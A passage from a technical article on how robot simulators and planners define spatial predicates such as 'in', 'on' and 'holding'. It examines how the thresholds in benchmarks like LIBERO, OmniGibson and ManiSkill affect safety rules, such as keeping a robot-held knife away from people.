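Someone who read only the documentation would expect different answers, including that the cork is in the mug. In June 2026, OmniGibson's guide to these predicates, *Object States*, still described "inside" in terms of rays that hit the container along at least two axes, much as in the older simulator.

Single-point tests are also not transitive, though people who write rules tend to assume that "inside" is. Proper parthood in RCC is transitive: if a is a proper part of b and b is a proper part of c, then a is a proper part of c. Full enclosure is transitive too. But suppose the mug stands at the front of a cupboard, with its centre 1 cm inside the opening and the ladle leaning outwards. The ladle's midpoint is 3.5 cm from the mug's axis, so it lies 2.5 cm outside the cupboard. By a single-point test, the ladle is in the mug and the mug is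 in the cupboard, but the ladle is not in the cupboard. A planner that relied on transitivity would wrongly infer that it is.

### Choosing a test for the task

*On Learning Scene-aware Generative State Abstractions for Task-level Mobile Manipulation Planning*, by Förster, Chung and colleagues, defines "inside" as full enclosure, so the contained object may not protrude from any opening. This is the right definition if the next step is to shut a drawer. A tall object can therefore be inside a drawer when it lies flat but not when it stands up past the sides. A single-point test could count the object as inside even with almost half of it sticking out.

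For a pen in a mug, full enclosure is hopeless. Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeManip*, wrote a set of reusable safety rules for manipulation, one of which requires a robot that starts to put an object into something not to release it until it is inside. In LTL notation,

G(PlaceInOnset → (¬Released U ObjInside)).

They explain the rule as releasing the object only once it is "fully inside", which makes sense for a plate going into a cabinet. Under Pek and colleagues' definition, a robot following this rule would hold the pen indefinitely, because an upright pen can never be enclosed in that mug. Under OmniGibson's test, the robot may let go as soon as the middle of the object has passed the edge, which is also roughly when a plate on a cabinet shelf stops tipping out.

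Neither kind of test works for a rule that a robot must never close a drawer while a person's hand is inside it. If a hand 18 cm long reaches 8 cm into the drawer, all the fingers are in the way, but both definitions return false because part of the hand is outside the drawer and its midpoint is 1 cm short of it. The rule needs the weakest relation, under which any overlap counts. Pek and colleagues provide one, ovlp, which holds when sd(A, B) ≤ 0. An English speaker would probably use the word "in" for the hand, the plate and the pen, even though each needs a different computation.

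### "On" as alignment plus contact

Most definitions of "on" require the upper object to be vertically in line with the lower one and touching it. iGibson 2.0 requires the supporting object to be directly below and in physical contact. The definition should presumably also require that the supporting object is not directly above, because a plate inside a cupboard has the cupboard both below and above it but isn't on top of it. The word "not" seems to be missing from this condition on Stanford's page, which as printed would require a table to be both below and above a cup standing on it.

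OmniGibson's *adjacency* code, which finds an object's neighbours, casts rays from the centre of the object's bounding box in 18 directions (one up, one down and 16 horizontal). One object counts as on top of another if the two touch and the first object's downward ray hits the second. This works well for a plate on a counter, even if the plate overhangs the edge, as long as its centre is over the counter. But an egg resting on a wire cooling rack may not count as on top of it, because the single downward ray can pass between two wires.

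The definition of "under" changed between iGibson and OmniGibson. iGibson does not require contact, so a shoe beneath a bed is under it. According to OmniGibson's guide, the objects must be touching, so the shoe would be under the bed only if it touched the bed's slats.

More seriously, the contact condition leaves gaps in safety rules. A knife on a chopping board touches the board and not the counter, so under these definitions a rule that no knife may be left on the counter permits one on a board, a folded tea towel or another knife. Similarly, an aerosol can standing in a frying pan isn't on the hob. Garrod and colleagues observe that people are more flexible and count a book as being on a table even with other books in between. A program can imitate them by chaining, so that anything on an object that is on the counter is on the counter too. The chain needs a limit, because the counter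 is itself on the floor and everything on it would otherwise count as being on the floor too.

### The rule in LIBERO

*LIBERO* (2023) introduced a set of simulated manipulation tasks that researchers now use very widely to compare robot controllers. In one of its suites, all ten tasks ask the robot to put a bowl on a plate, so the definition of "on" decides every score. RoboVerse, a project that rebuilt the benchmark in its own simulator, documents the definitions. It checked its versions against the originals on recorded demonstrations of all 130 tasks and found no mismatch. For two objects, "on" requires that

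- one is above the other,
- they are in contact, and
- their centres are aligned horizontally.

*VLALagBench* sets the limit for the last condition at 3 cm in a bowl-and-plate task, so a small bowl sitting securely 4 cm from the middle of a 20 cm plate doesn't count as on the plate. A bowl still in the gripper can count as on the plate as soon as it makes contact, because the definition doesn't take weight into account. In *SPECOLA*, a tool for monitoring such tasks, Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026) point out that the benchmark's threshold can lead to different success rates for controllers that perform a task successfully in different ways. For example, a robot that always put the bowl down 4 cm off centre would score zero, even though most people would consider the task done.

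Checking that centres are aligned can't work for a table, since few things on a table are within 3 cm of its middle. LIBERO has a second version of "on" for marked regions, such as the top of a cabinet. The object must be over the region and touch whatever the region belongs to. Regions on the table belong to no object in the code, so LIBERO checks only position for them.

For "in", LIBERO checks whether a point lies inside a box whose floor has been lowered by 1 cm. RoboVerse calls this tolerance the floor slack, and it is needed for a sugar cube on the bottom of a mug to count as inside the mug.

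An object that is only passing through a region can satisfy a test of position. *Beyond Success* (2025), which adapted eight of the tasks to judge how well a robot performs them, adds conditions for putting a ketchup bottle in a basket. Besides being in the basket region, the bottle must be on the bottom of the basket, with the robot still holding it at the moment of release. Otherwise, a robot could drop the bottle from above and succeed while it is still falling. RoboVerse's *stack_cube* task, which involves putting one cube on another, also requires the upper cube to be static and the robot to have let go. These conditions test whether the lower object supports the upper one, which alignment and contact don't establish.

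### What people mean by "in" and "on"

A theory from psychology explains why such conditions keep turning up. On this functional account, which Garrod and colleagues present, "in" and "on" describe which object controls another's position. A container contains something if moving the container would also move the thing, through some degree of enclosure. A surface supports something if it controls the thing's position against a force, normally gravity, through some degree of contact. A light bulb is in its socket, although most of it sticks out, because it moves with the socket. A pear hanging on a string within a bowl is a poor example of "in" because the string determines where the pear is.

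To test the account for "in", they filmed a glass bowl and a table-tennis ball in five positions, from the bottom of the bowl to well above the rim. They filmed each position with and without other balls surrounding and supporting the target, and in both cases with and without a wire attaching it to a stand, for a total of 20 scenes. One group of 53 students rated "the ball is in the bowl" from 1 to 5. A second group of 67, who never saw the sentence, watched an empty bowl being pushed sideways and judged whether the ball and the bowl in each scene would keep their arrangement if someone moved the bowl like that.

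| Position of the ball | Mean rating of "in" (1 to 5) | Share who expected no change |
|---|---|---|
| On the bottom | 4.8 | 86% |
| Between the bottom and the rim | 4.6 | 74% |
| Level with the rim | 2.2 | 40% |
| Above the rim | 1.9 | 40% |
| Higher still | 1.6 | 34% |

Ratings for "in" drop sharply at the container's rim, whereas ratings for "near" decline gradually with distance. The rim is therefore a reasonable natural boundary for programmers to use when defining "in".

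Support and the wire also affected ratings when the target ball was level with the rim or above it. Ratings were higher when other balls held the target up, and lower in some of these scenes when the wire was attached. Neither made any difference below the rim. Across the 20 scenes, the two groups' answers correlated at 0.83. Some of that correlation must reflect height, since both measures fall at the rim. The effects of the supporting balls and the wire at a fixed height are therefore better evidence for the theory than the correlation.

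The second experiment held the geometry constant. In all six scenes, a heavy weight rested on a plank and had a string or chain attached to it. The other end of the string or chain was loose, attached to a support above but slack, or attached and taut. Seventy students rated the sentence "the weight is on the plank", and 37 others judged what would happen if someone took the plank away. The more the weight seemed to depend on the plank, the more readily people said it was "on" the plank, with a correlation of 0.98. Six scenes are few, but the result counts against every definition of "on" based on alignment and contact. Those definitions return "true" for all six scenes, because the weight was always above the plank and touching it.

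Other experiments also suggest that the use of "in" depends on more than geometry. Coventry (1999), in *Function, geometry and spatial prepositions*, found that in a functional context people used "in" more, and rated it higher, for scenes where the object wasn't spatially contained. Coventry and Prat-Sala (2001), in *Object-specific function, geometry, and the comprehension of in and on*, placed objects on top of piles in various containers. People thought "in" more appropriate when the container was a kind that holds solids, such as a suitcase, than when it was a kind that holds liquids, such as an aquarium. A purely geometric test would miss this difference because it doesn't represent what a container is for. *Spatial Prepositions and Vague Quantifiers* reports an attempt to implement a later framework by Coventry and Garrod (2004), which combines information about where objects are with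 information about what they are.

Garrod and colleagues settle on a mixed theory in which clear enclosure is enough for "in", as with a plane in a cloud, and control matters when the enclosure is marginal. They add that a plane in the hollow of a bowl-shaped cloud would not be in the cloud. This fits poorly with their own data, in which an open bowl was enough enclosure for the table-tennis balls. The theory does account for the ladle, which is mostly outside the mug but moves with it. It also accounts for an example that Feist and Gentner (2012), in *Multiple Influences on the Use of English Spatial Prepositions*, cite against purely geometric definitions, where people say an apple at the top of a pile of fruit is "in the bowl" although it lies beyond the bowl's interior.

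People agree closely about clear cases. In *A benchmark dataset for perceiving object spatial relationships*, Woo, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026) showed 40 people a picture of one object supporting, containing, covering, hiding or being attached to another. The participants then chose which of two other pictures, with different objects and viewpoints, showed the same relation, and they were right 97% of the time. The best pre-trained vision network tested scored 67.5%, where guessing would give 50%. A robot couldn't reliably identify these relations from its camera images using networks of that kind alone.

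### Computing control

A robot with a physics simulator could test the second group's question directly by copying the scene, moving the container and checking whether the object moves with it. OmniGibson already does something similar when it places an object inside a container on request. It puts the object at a random point in the marked volume, rejects the attempt if nothing touches the object within half a second, lets it settle, and checks that it is still inside and hasn't pushed the container away or swung its lid open. But when a program queries whether an object is inside, OmniGibson skips these checks and tests only the one point, so a pear on a string counts as inside.

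The simulated push would need accurate values for mass and friction, which a real robot rarely has. Someone would also have to choose the movement and its strength, and both affect the result. If the robot slides the upturned mug along the counter, the pea underneath moves with it, but if the robot lifts the mug, the pea stays behind. With a friction coefficient of 0.3, a cup standing on a tray begins to slip when the tray accelerates at about 3 m/s², so the test would show that the tray controls the cup only if the push were gentler than that.

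## How does a robot decide that it is holding something?

Holding is another relation in which one thing controls the position of another. Because the robot's own hand is in control here, the robot can lift its hand and check whether the object moves with it, instead of simulating the lift. But it can't do that at every moment, and if the object is a knife and someone is standing nearby, the trial lift may be what the rule ought to prevent. So a robot usually has to infer holding from other signals, many of which come from the hand and wrist.

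A definition of holding(knife) has to include contact, force, and motion that the knife shares with the hand, because distance alone is not enough. Suppose the kitchen arm's fingers rest against both sides of a knife handle without squeezing, and then squeeze with 20 N. Neither the fingers nor the handle moves by more than a fraction of a millimetre, so every pose and distance stays practically the same. But when the arm rises, the knife comes up with it only if the fingers are squeezing.

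### Finger opening and grip force

The crudest approach is to assume that the robot is holding an object once it has commanded its gripper to close, even if the gripper has closed on air. In the forum thread *Detecting Contact on the Gripper for Stretch RE1*, the user Edelio_Taboada was told that the robot's grasping demo simply closed the gripper and assumed it had grabbed the object.

Robotiq makes grippers that have no touch sensors and report an object whenever the fingers stop before reaching the requested position. This method fails if the requested position matches the object's width, because the fingers then complete their motion and the gripper reports no object. Robotiq therefore advises requesting a position well beyond the expected width. The grippers use a separate code for objects they meet while opening, so a program that checks only the closing code would miss a mug held from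 the inside by spread fingers.

Thin objects are difficult because the fingers stop almost where they would if the hand were empty. The tue-robotics module *robot_smach_states.manipulation.active_grasp_detector* closes the gripper slightly and compares the position of the hand's motor before and after, but it can't detect whether the robot is holding an object that is too small or thin. According to its documentation, a difference *above* the threshold means the robot is holding something. This looks reversed, since fingers closing on air should move further than fingers that meet an object.

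A robot can also test for holding by grip force, which it can estimate from the current in the gripper's motor if it has no force sensors. The force needed depends on the object. Two fingers can lift a weight by friction only if their combined squeeze is at least the weight divided by the coefficient of friction. NVIDIA's *Joint Parameter Tuning Example* calculates about 166 N in total, or 83 N per finger, for a 5 kg box with a coefficient of 0.3. By the same formula, a 200 g knife needs 3.3 N per finger, or 10 N if the handle is wet and the coefficient falls to 0.1. A threshold of 5 N per finger would therefore count the wet knife as held while it was slipping out.

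An empty gripper can also produce this signal, because its fingers can press against each other as hard as they would against a handle. Checking for a gap between the fingers reliably distinguishes an empty gripper from one holding a thick object, but not from one holding a blade.

Thin objects can also reduce the grip force. *Custom Robots*, a tutorial for the ManiSkill robot simulator, sets the closing target 1 cm past the point where the fingers meet to help grip thin objects. The controller pushes each finger with a force proportional to its distance from the target, at 1,000 N per metre. On a blade 2 mm thick, each finger stops 1 mm from the middle. A target at the middle would produce only 1 N per finger, while the target 1 cm beyond it produces 11 N.

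### Touch and shared motion

Touch sensors on the fingertips can show whether both fingers are pressing on something from opposite sides. They also need a threshold. Max Planck Society's *About the Robot Platform* warns that the robot's fingertip sensors, which give readings from 0 to 1, typically read above zero when they are touching nothing. Even perfect sensors would give the same result for a gripped knife in the air and a gripped knife still wedged in its block.

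The last signal is whether the object moves with the hand. A program can express the object's pose in coordinates attached to the hand, and count the object as held if that pose changes by less than, say, 5 mm while the hand travels at least 5 cm. This test comes closest to what people mean by holding, but it works only while the hand is moving, because a knife lying on the counter also keeps a constant pose relative to a still hand. A knife that the hand is merely pushing along the counter would pass too. The robot also needs a camera to follow the object, which the fingers partly hide.

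Finger position, motor current and simple touch sensors can show that something is in the hand, but not which object it is. Identifying the object is easy in simulation, where ManiSkill lets a program check whether the robot is grasping a particular object or anything at all. A real robot may have to assume it has picked up whatever it reached for. If it reached for a spatula and came up with the knife lying next to it, holding(knife) would stay false.

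### An internal flag and a force test

Stanford's iGibson 2.0 avoids all of this by reading a flag. An object is in the agent's hand if "assistive grasping" is active on it, a mode in which the simulator attaches the object to the hand. The predicate can't be wrong about the simulated world, because the attachment makes the object follow the hand. But the attachment also prevents slipping, so a controller tested this way is never tested on a knife that slips. OmniGibson, the successor to iGibson, sets the grasping mode to "physical" by default in its *Robot* code.

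ManiSkill, a simulator, uses contact forces to determine whether a robot is holding an object. According to its *Advanced Features*, it calculates the force between the object and each finger of a two-finger gripper, and checks that both fingers are touching the object. The check can also limit the angle between each contact force and the direction in which the finger opens. For a task in which the robot pushes a peg into a hole, ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.peg_insertion_side* sets this limit to 20° to exclude awkward grasps.

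Friction determines which grasps the limit excludes. With a coefficient of 0.3, the simulator's default for materials, the force on a flat surface can tilt at most 17° from the perpendicular. A peg lying flat between the fingers therefore always passes, but one caught by an edge can fail.

The robot learns from a reward that depends on this check. It gets one point for grasping the peg, and it can earn the points for lining up the peg and approaching the hole only if the check is true. Withholding points for an awkward grasp makes sense because such a grasp would make the insertion harder. The same setting would be a poor choice for the knife rule, because the "holding" label would be false for a knife caught by an edge of its handle, which is at least as dangerous as one in a good grip.

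### A decision tree for a humanoid robot

In 2022, Hegemann, Zechmeister and colleagues, in *Learning Symbolic Failure Detection for Grasping and Mobile Manipulation Tasks*, built a failure detector for the humanoid robot ARMAR-6 around a predicate called "object in hand". A sensor in the wrist measures a force f, and the program records a reference force f_ref shortly before each grasp. The predicate is true when

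‖f‖ − ‖f_ref‖ ≥ τ,

where ‖f‖ is the size of the force and τ is the threshold. If the sensor carries a hand weighing 10 N and the hand lifts a 2 N knife, the reading goes from 10 N to 12 N.

Other predicates record whether the hand is moving, whether it is approaching its target, whether the fingers are opening or closing, and whether the robot's base is moving. A decision tree turns these into a single state. While the robot is picking something up, the first branch depends on "object in hand". If it is true, the state is holding, lifting or carrying, depending on what is moving. If it is false, the state is, for example, reaching or grasping.

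The researchers ran a pick-and-place task 50 times and used the 18 successful runs to count how often each state followed another. The detector treats a transition as a failure if its estimated probability is too low. In one trial, the object was pulled out of the robot's hand on the way to the target. The state changed from carrying the object to only moving the base, which had never happened in a successful run, and the robot went back to start again.

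They tested the detector on 103 attempts with objects from a nuclear decommissioning scenario and 50 with household objects:

| Objects | Successful attempts | Of these, flagged as failures | Failed attempts | Of these, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decommissioning | 40 | 9 | 63 | 1 |
| Household | 19 | 4 | 31 | 0 |

Hegemann and colleagues summarise this as an F1 score of 93%, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of failures that the detector caught. But the detector wrongly flagged 13 of the 59 successful attempts (22%) as failures. Most of these errors occurred because the wrist force stayed below the threshold even though the object was in the hand. A camera check on whether the robot had put the object down caused some of the others, but the reported scores imply that 11 of the 13 would have occurred without it. The detector missed one failure, a failed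 grasp after which "object in hand" was wrongly true.

This balance of errors suits a failure detector, because a false alarm only causes a restart. For the knife rule, missing a held object is the worse error. If a knife is too light to reach the threshold, the robot would treat its gripper as empty and could carry the knife right up to someone.

### Weighing several sensors

*Symbolic State Estimation with Predicates for Contact-Rich Manipulation Tasks* (Migimatsu, Lian and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how a single threshold can fail. A robot lowers a mug until it senses more than 2 N of force, then opens its gripper. If noise or a knock produces that reading while the mug is still in the air, the robot drops it.

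Their alternative keeps a probability b(s) for every symbolic state s and updates it with each new observation o:

b(s) ∝ O(o | s, a) × Σ T(s | s′, a) b(s′).

The sum runs over the possible previous states s′. T is the probability that action a leads from s′ to s, and O is the probability of the observation if the state is now s. With several sensors, O is the product of their separate probabilities.

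The study was about inserting connectors, but holding can illustrate its method. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that it has the knife. The wrist force is below its threshold, which happens in 20% of readings with a knife in the hand and 95% without one. The fingers have stopped before closing fully, which happens in 95% of readings with a knife and 2% without. Multiplying gives 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.171 for holding and 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.0019 for not holding, so the finger position outweighs the low force and the probability of holding rises to 99%.

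The researchers recorded 120 runs of eight insertion tasks, using four connectors (including USB) and four pegs. They labelled each moment as above the surface, on it, aligned with the hole, in the hole, or fallen. Nine classifiers each estimated one predicate, four from motion and force and five from camera images.

The combined estimate was right 92% of the time, compared with 81% for a classifier that predicted the state directly and 72% for hand-tuned thresholds. It was weaker on brief states, such as the aligned state, which lasts less than half a second. When all the states counted equally, its average F1 score was only 0.67, compared with 0.34 for the thresholds. On a task missing from the training data, its accuracy fell to 80%. Using only motion and force gave 87%, so including the camera reduced accuracy in that test. In live trials with three connectors, the robot succeeded in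 43 of 60 attempts using the combined estimate and in 22 using the thresholds.

The gain in live trials is large enough to take seriously, but it wouldn't necessarily carry over to holding. None of the nine predicates describes the grip, so there was no separate state for a connector slipping between the fingers. The updates also treat successive readings as independent evidence, but a light knife gives a low reading every time because it is light. With the figures above and only the wrist sensor, three low readings in a row would lower the probability of holding from 90% to 8% if nothing else changed it, even though the second and third add almost no information.

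### Four awkward ways to have a knife

The tests disagree most when the robot has some control over a knife but isn't gripping it in the ordinary way. The table shows their results for a two-finger gripper, assuming as before that the wrist sensor carries the hand's weight.

| Situation | Fingers stopped short | Wrist force above reference | Both fingers pressing inwards | Constant pose in the hand |
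|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed fingertips pin the knife flat on the counter | no | only if the arm presses very hard | no | only while the knife slides with the hand |
| The knife lies across the closed fingers | no | yes, if it is heavy enough | no | yes, if the arm moves gently |
| The knife hangs from one finger by a hole in its handle | no | yes, if it is heavy enough | no | no, because it swings |
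| The robot and a person both grip the knife | yes | depends on who carries the weight | yes | usually |

A rule meant to keep robot-driven blades away from people should count all four as holding.

When the hand pins an object to the counter, pressing down takes load off the wrist sensor. If a hand weighing 10 N presses with 5 N, the reading falls to 5 N, and it doesn't exceed the 10 N reference until the arm presses with more than 20 N. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.digital_twins.so100_arm.grasp_cube* requires the robot to lift a cube as well as grasp it, which is reasonable for a pick-up task, but an arm can drag a knife across the counter into someone's hand without lifting it. Counting the pinned knife as held does little harm, because the arm can let go and leave it lying there.

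A scooped object is supported from below rather than gripped. Lecture slides from the University of Bonn define grasp closure as the ability to maintain a grasp under every possible disturbance, either because the shape of the fingers locks the object in place or because they apply enough force. A knife lying across the fingers has neither kind of closure, since a small tilt would make it fall. A definition of holding that required closure would therefore exclude this knife, even though it is more likely to fall on someone than a firmly gripped one. A knife on a chopping board that the robot is carrying also counts as scooped, even though the fingers never touch it.

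When an object hangs from one hooked finger, any test for opposing contacts fails because only that finger touches it. A test for constant pose also fails because the object can swing. If a 25 cm knife swings by 30°, its tip moves 12.5 cm sideways. The program should count the knife as held if it stays attached at one point, and measure "near" from anywhere the tip could swing.

When a robot hands a knife to a person, both briefly hold it. As the person gradually takes the weight, the force at the robot's wrist can fall below the threshold for holding while the robot's fingers are still clamped on the handle. If the person pulls then, the blade may jerk. The "holding" label should stay true until the robot's fingers have let go.

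The kitchen rule then forbids handing anyone a knife, because the gripper has to be near the person during a handover. Ending "holding" as soon as the person has a grip wouldn't make the handover legal, since the arm would already have broken the rule by bringing the knife over. It would also hide an exception in the labelling function, where people reading the rule won't see it. A designer who wants to allow handovers should write the exception into the formula. Otherwise, the arm can put the knife on the counter for the person to pick up.

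### Picking up and letting go

Suppose the robot's fingers close on a knife's handle at 0 s and its arm lifts the knife at 1 s. The arm lowers the knife until the board takes its weight at 10 s, and the fingers open at 11 s. A grip-force test is true from about 0 to 11 s, but the wrist-force test is true only from about 1 to 10 s, so it is false for a second at each end while the robot has a firm grip on the knife. That may be fine for deciding whether a pick-up succeeded, but the knife rule needs the label to become true when the fingers first close on the handle, or even when they touch it.

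The robot needs different evidence to decide that it has let go of the knife. Open fingers don't prove this, because a wet or greasy handle can stick to one of them, and a fully open gripper reports no object even then. A better test is whether the knife is lying still on something else, clear of the hand. Hegemann and colleagues use a similar check when their robot puts an object down. Their program checks the wrist force and also requires a large enough change between depth-camera images of the scene taken before and after. Small objects sometimes changed the scene too little, and the check doesn't identify the object, so the program would also need to recognise the knife. The tests for holding and letting go use different signals, whereas hysteresis applies two thresholds to the same signal.

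A rule that requires the robot to be holding something needs a strict definition of "holding". If the arm must never lift a pan of hot oil unless it is holding the pan, then "holding" should become true only after the robot has confirmed that its grip is firm, and become false at the first sign of slipping.

Under the cautious definition for knives, holding(knife) would stay true while a dropped knife was falling, which is not how people normally use the word "holding". But the definition would prevent a shield from making the label false just by opening the robot's fingers above someone's foot.

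## Can boundaries be learned from examples or written by language models?

People either picked the thresholds described so far or derived them from formulas. A robot can also learn a boundary from a teacher's answers, from the effects of actions or from what helps it plan, and a language model can write one. These methods work well for many household tasks. But none of them fits the boundary to the distance at which a knife becomes dangerous, so a better fit doesn't necessarily make a safer rule.

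### Asking a teacher

The most direct method is to show a robot labelled scenes and fit a classifier to them. Suppose a teacher calls gaps of 5, 12 and 25 cm near and gaps of 40 and 70 cm not near. Any threshold between 25 and 40 cm agrees with all five labels. The robot can halve this range by asking about a gap at its midpoint, and four such questions narrow it from 15 cm to less than 1 cm. Researchers call this active learning because the learner chooses its own examples.

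Kulick, Toussaint and colleagues, in *Active Learning for Teaching a Robot Grounded Relational Symbols*, had a person teach a robot symbols for the geometric properties of objects. The robot modelled each symbol with a Gaussian process, according to Mees, Abdo and colleagues in *Metric Learning for Generalizing Spatial Relations to New Objects* (2017). This classifier gives each scene a probability instead of a yes or no, so the robot can ask about the examples that would make it more confident. The robot in *Embodied Active Learning of Relational State Abstractions for Bilevel Planning* (2023) estimates its uncertainty with a group of small neural networks, and it performed worse without them. It asked more about harder predicates, and in two of the test environments most of its questions were about On, which depends on the three-dimensional poses of two blocks.

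A learner can't resolve its uncertainty about a boundary by asking a teacher who is also unsure. People's ratings of "near" fall gradually with distance, so a teacher who sees the same 32 cm gap on two different days may well give different answers.

Mees and colleagues' robot learns how similar spatial relations are instead of using fixed categories. It describes a pair of objects by three histograms, two of angles between points on the surfaces and one of distances between the closest points. It then learns a measure of similarity that puts scenes with the same relation close together and other scenes further apart. After a teacher shows it a toy in a basket, it can look for a similar way to place a spoon and a cup. This suits tidying up. However, the distance histogram has steps of 6 cm, and the method uses only the objects' shapes, their relative pose and the direction of gravity, so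 it would treat a knife and a palette knife of the same shape alike.

In *Interactive and Incremental Learning of Spatial Object Relations from Human Demonstrations*, Kartmann and Asfour (2023) start with a robot that has no geometric model of any relation. When someone tells it to put a cup close to a bottle, it asks for a demonstration. It uses the demonstration to build a probability distribution over horizontal distance, direction and height, and updates the distribution after each new demonstration without needing the old ones.

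Suppose people put the cup 10, 14 and then 30 cm from the bottle, and the robot models only the distance, as a normal distribution. After one demonstration the mean is 10 cm and there is no spread, so the robot can only copy what it saw. After two, the mean is 12 cm and the standard deviation is 2 cm. The third raises the mean to 18 cm and the standard deviation to 8.6 cm. Kartmann and Asfour use the distribution to choose where to put objects, so they don't need a boundary. If a programmer counted everything within two standard deviations of the mean as close, the third demonstration would move the outer limit from 16 to 35 cm.

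All these systems fit the boundary to how a teacher uses a word or arranges objects, and a teacher looking at a counter can't see how quickly the arm brakes. A safety engineer could label each scene by whether the arm would stop in time, but would have to calculate the stopping distance for every scene, and the robot could use that calculation directly instead of learning from the labels.

### Learning from what actions change

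Labelling scenes by hand is slow because so many statements could be made about each one. *Grounding Predicates through Actions* (Migimatsu and Bohg, 2021) gets its labels from videos labelled only with the action. If a video shows a person picking up a cup, the cup is not in the hand at the start and is in the hand at the end.

For each kind of action, an expert writes down once what must be true before and after it. A program then applies these conditions to every video of that action. Where the conditions allow alternatives, the program keeps only what the alternatives have in common. For example, if putting a cup down could leave it on a table or on a shelf, the program labels "in the hand" as false and both "on the table" and "on the shelf" as unknown. A neural network then learns to predict the predicates from an image with boxes around the objects, using only the statements labeled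 true or false.

Migimatsu and Bohg applied this to 132,853 videos of people handling everyday objects, with 35 predicates that produce 151 statements per scene. On average, an action's conditions determine whether about 37 of the 151 are true. They estimate that writing the conditions takes four working days, compared with 690 days to label the same number of statements by hand. Both figures are rough because they are based on assumed times of ten minutes to write the conditions for each action and ten minutes to label each video.

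The overall F1 score was 0.92, but the average across predicates was only 0.65. The table gives the scores for some of the spatial predicates when training gave more weight to rare predicates.

| Predicate | Share of all labels | Precision (share of "true" predictions that were right) | Recall (share of true cases found) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| touching | 16% | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| in | 10% | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
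| next to | 2% | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| on | 4% | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| far | 8% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

The test labels also come from the action conditions, so these scores measure agreement with those conditions rather than with a person's judgment of the picture. The result for "far" is still striking, and rarity can't explain it, because "far" has more labels than "on" or "next to".

The cause may be the way actions define the word. In an earlier system that Migimatsu and Bohg describe, pushing a block makes it far and pulling it makes it not far. Suppose one person pushes a cup from 20 to 30 cm away, and another pushes a cup from 40 to 50 cm. The labels make 30 cm far and 40 cm not far, and no distance threshold can fit both labels. If the conditions for these videos work the same way, even a perfect network would do badly.

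Even for predicates with high scores, the labels only loosely constrain the boundary, because they describe the scene before and after an action, and the predicate may change value anywhere in between. One classifier might turn "holding" on when the fingers first touch a knife, and another only when the knife leaves the board. Both would fit the labels perfectly, but the knife rule requires the first classifier.

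Migimatsu and Bohg also tested the method in a simulated grid of rooms, doors and chests, where they knew every true label. With 10,000 examples, partial labels gave an F1 score of 0.96, compared with 1.00 for complete labels, and with 100,000 examples the gap disappeared. This is encouraging, but a chest in that world is either locked or unlocked, so there are no borderline cases to classify. The network trained on the human videos also worked on a real robot that cleared fruit into containers and revised its plan ten times a second.

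This method fits the boundary to the effects of actions such as picking up, pushing and opening. To learn about harm in the same way, a network would need many videos of robots cutting people. It would then learn to recognise a cut, but the arm should stop well before a cut happens.

### Inventing predicates that help a planner

In the two methods above, a person still chooses the predicates. In *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning*, Silver, Chitnis and colleagues (2023) let a program invent them. In bilevel planning, a robot first searches for a plan made of symbols, such as "pick up block 2, stack it on block 3", and then for the exact grasps and positions needed to carry it out. With poor symbols, the first search keeps producing plans that the second can't complete.

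The program receives 50 to 200 demonstrations and the few predicates needed to state goals, such as On and OnTable. It generates 200 candidate predicates, adds whichever most reduces the estimated planning time, and repeats until nothing helps. Running the full planner for every candidate set would take far too long, so the program estimates the chance that a symbolic plan will work from its length alone:

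p = (1 − ε) × ε^|n − n*|

Here n is the number of steps in the symbolic plan, n* is the number in the demonstration, and ε is 0.00001. The reasoning is that the demonstrator would have used a shorter plan if one existed.

Their example is a task in which block 1 must end up on block 2 and block 2 on block 3, while block 4 is sitting on block 2. If the other blocks are free on the table, a real solution takes six steps. The formula then gives these chances for the plans that the search finds at each stage:

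| Predicates available | Plan found | Steps | Estimated chance of working |
|---|---|---|---|
| On, OnTable | stack 2 on 3, stack 1 on 2, without picking either up | 2 | about 10⁻²⁰ |
| also Holding | pick up 2, stack it, pick up 1, stack it | 4 | about 10⁻¹⁰ |
| also NothingAbove | pick up 4, then pick up 2 while still holding 4, and so on | 5 | about 10⁻⁵ |
| also HandEmpty | pick up 4, put it down, then continue as in the second row | 6 | 0.99999 |

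People supplied the names afterwards. The program itself only has tests that make its plans come out at the right length.

On new tasks in four simulated environments, with a ten-second limit, the planner solved between 96.8% and 100% of the problems using the invented predicates. It solved between 98.4% and 100% using hand-designed predicates, and between 0% and 39.6% using the goal predicates alone. In one environment, planning was about seven times faster with the invented predicates than with the hand-designed ones. One invented predicate was true when a block was not yet on any target, so the planner skipped actions that moved blocks already in place.

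An appendix to the 2022 version of *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning* explains how the thresholds are chosen. The program compares one measured feature of one object with a constant. It tries the middle of the range that the feature covers in the demonstrations, then the quarter points, then the eighths, and it counts each finer division as more complex. In the blocks environment, the simulator already determines what counts as a grasp, and one of the features is a bit that records whether the robot has grasped the block. A test for holding therefore only has to check whether the bit is above 0.5, and any other constant between 0 and 1 would work as well.

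The constant would matter for "near". The distance between a gripper and a person depends on two objects, not one, so someone would have to add it to the data as a feature. If it ranged from 0 to 2 m in the demonstrations, the program would first try 1 m, then 0.5 and 1.5 m. If one demonstration included a person 4 m away, it would try 2 m, then 1 and 3 m, even though the arm and its brakes had not changed.

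The program keeps a predicate only if it makes planning more efficient. Carrying a knife past someone's elbow doesn't make a plan fail, so a predicate that detected this wouldn't help planning. Silver and colleagues also add a small penalty for complexity, mainly to keep out predicates that don't affect planning, and this penalty could remove a test for danger.

### Having a model answer the question or write the test

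A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, can judge a predicate by looking at the scene. In *VisualPredicator*, Liang, Kumar and colleagues (2025) have such a model write each predicate as a short Python program. The program can read measurements and can also send part of the camera image back to the model with a statement to judge. In one example, the test for holding a block first reads the position of the fingers and returns false if they are open. Otherwise it crops the image to the robot and the block and has the model judge whether the robot is holding that block. The model also receives the previous image, action and answer, because the arm often hides what the fingers are doing.

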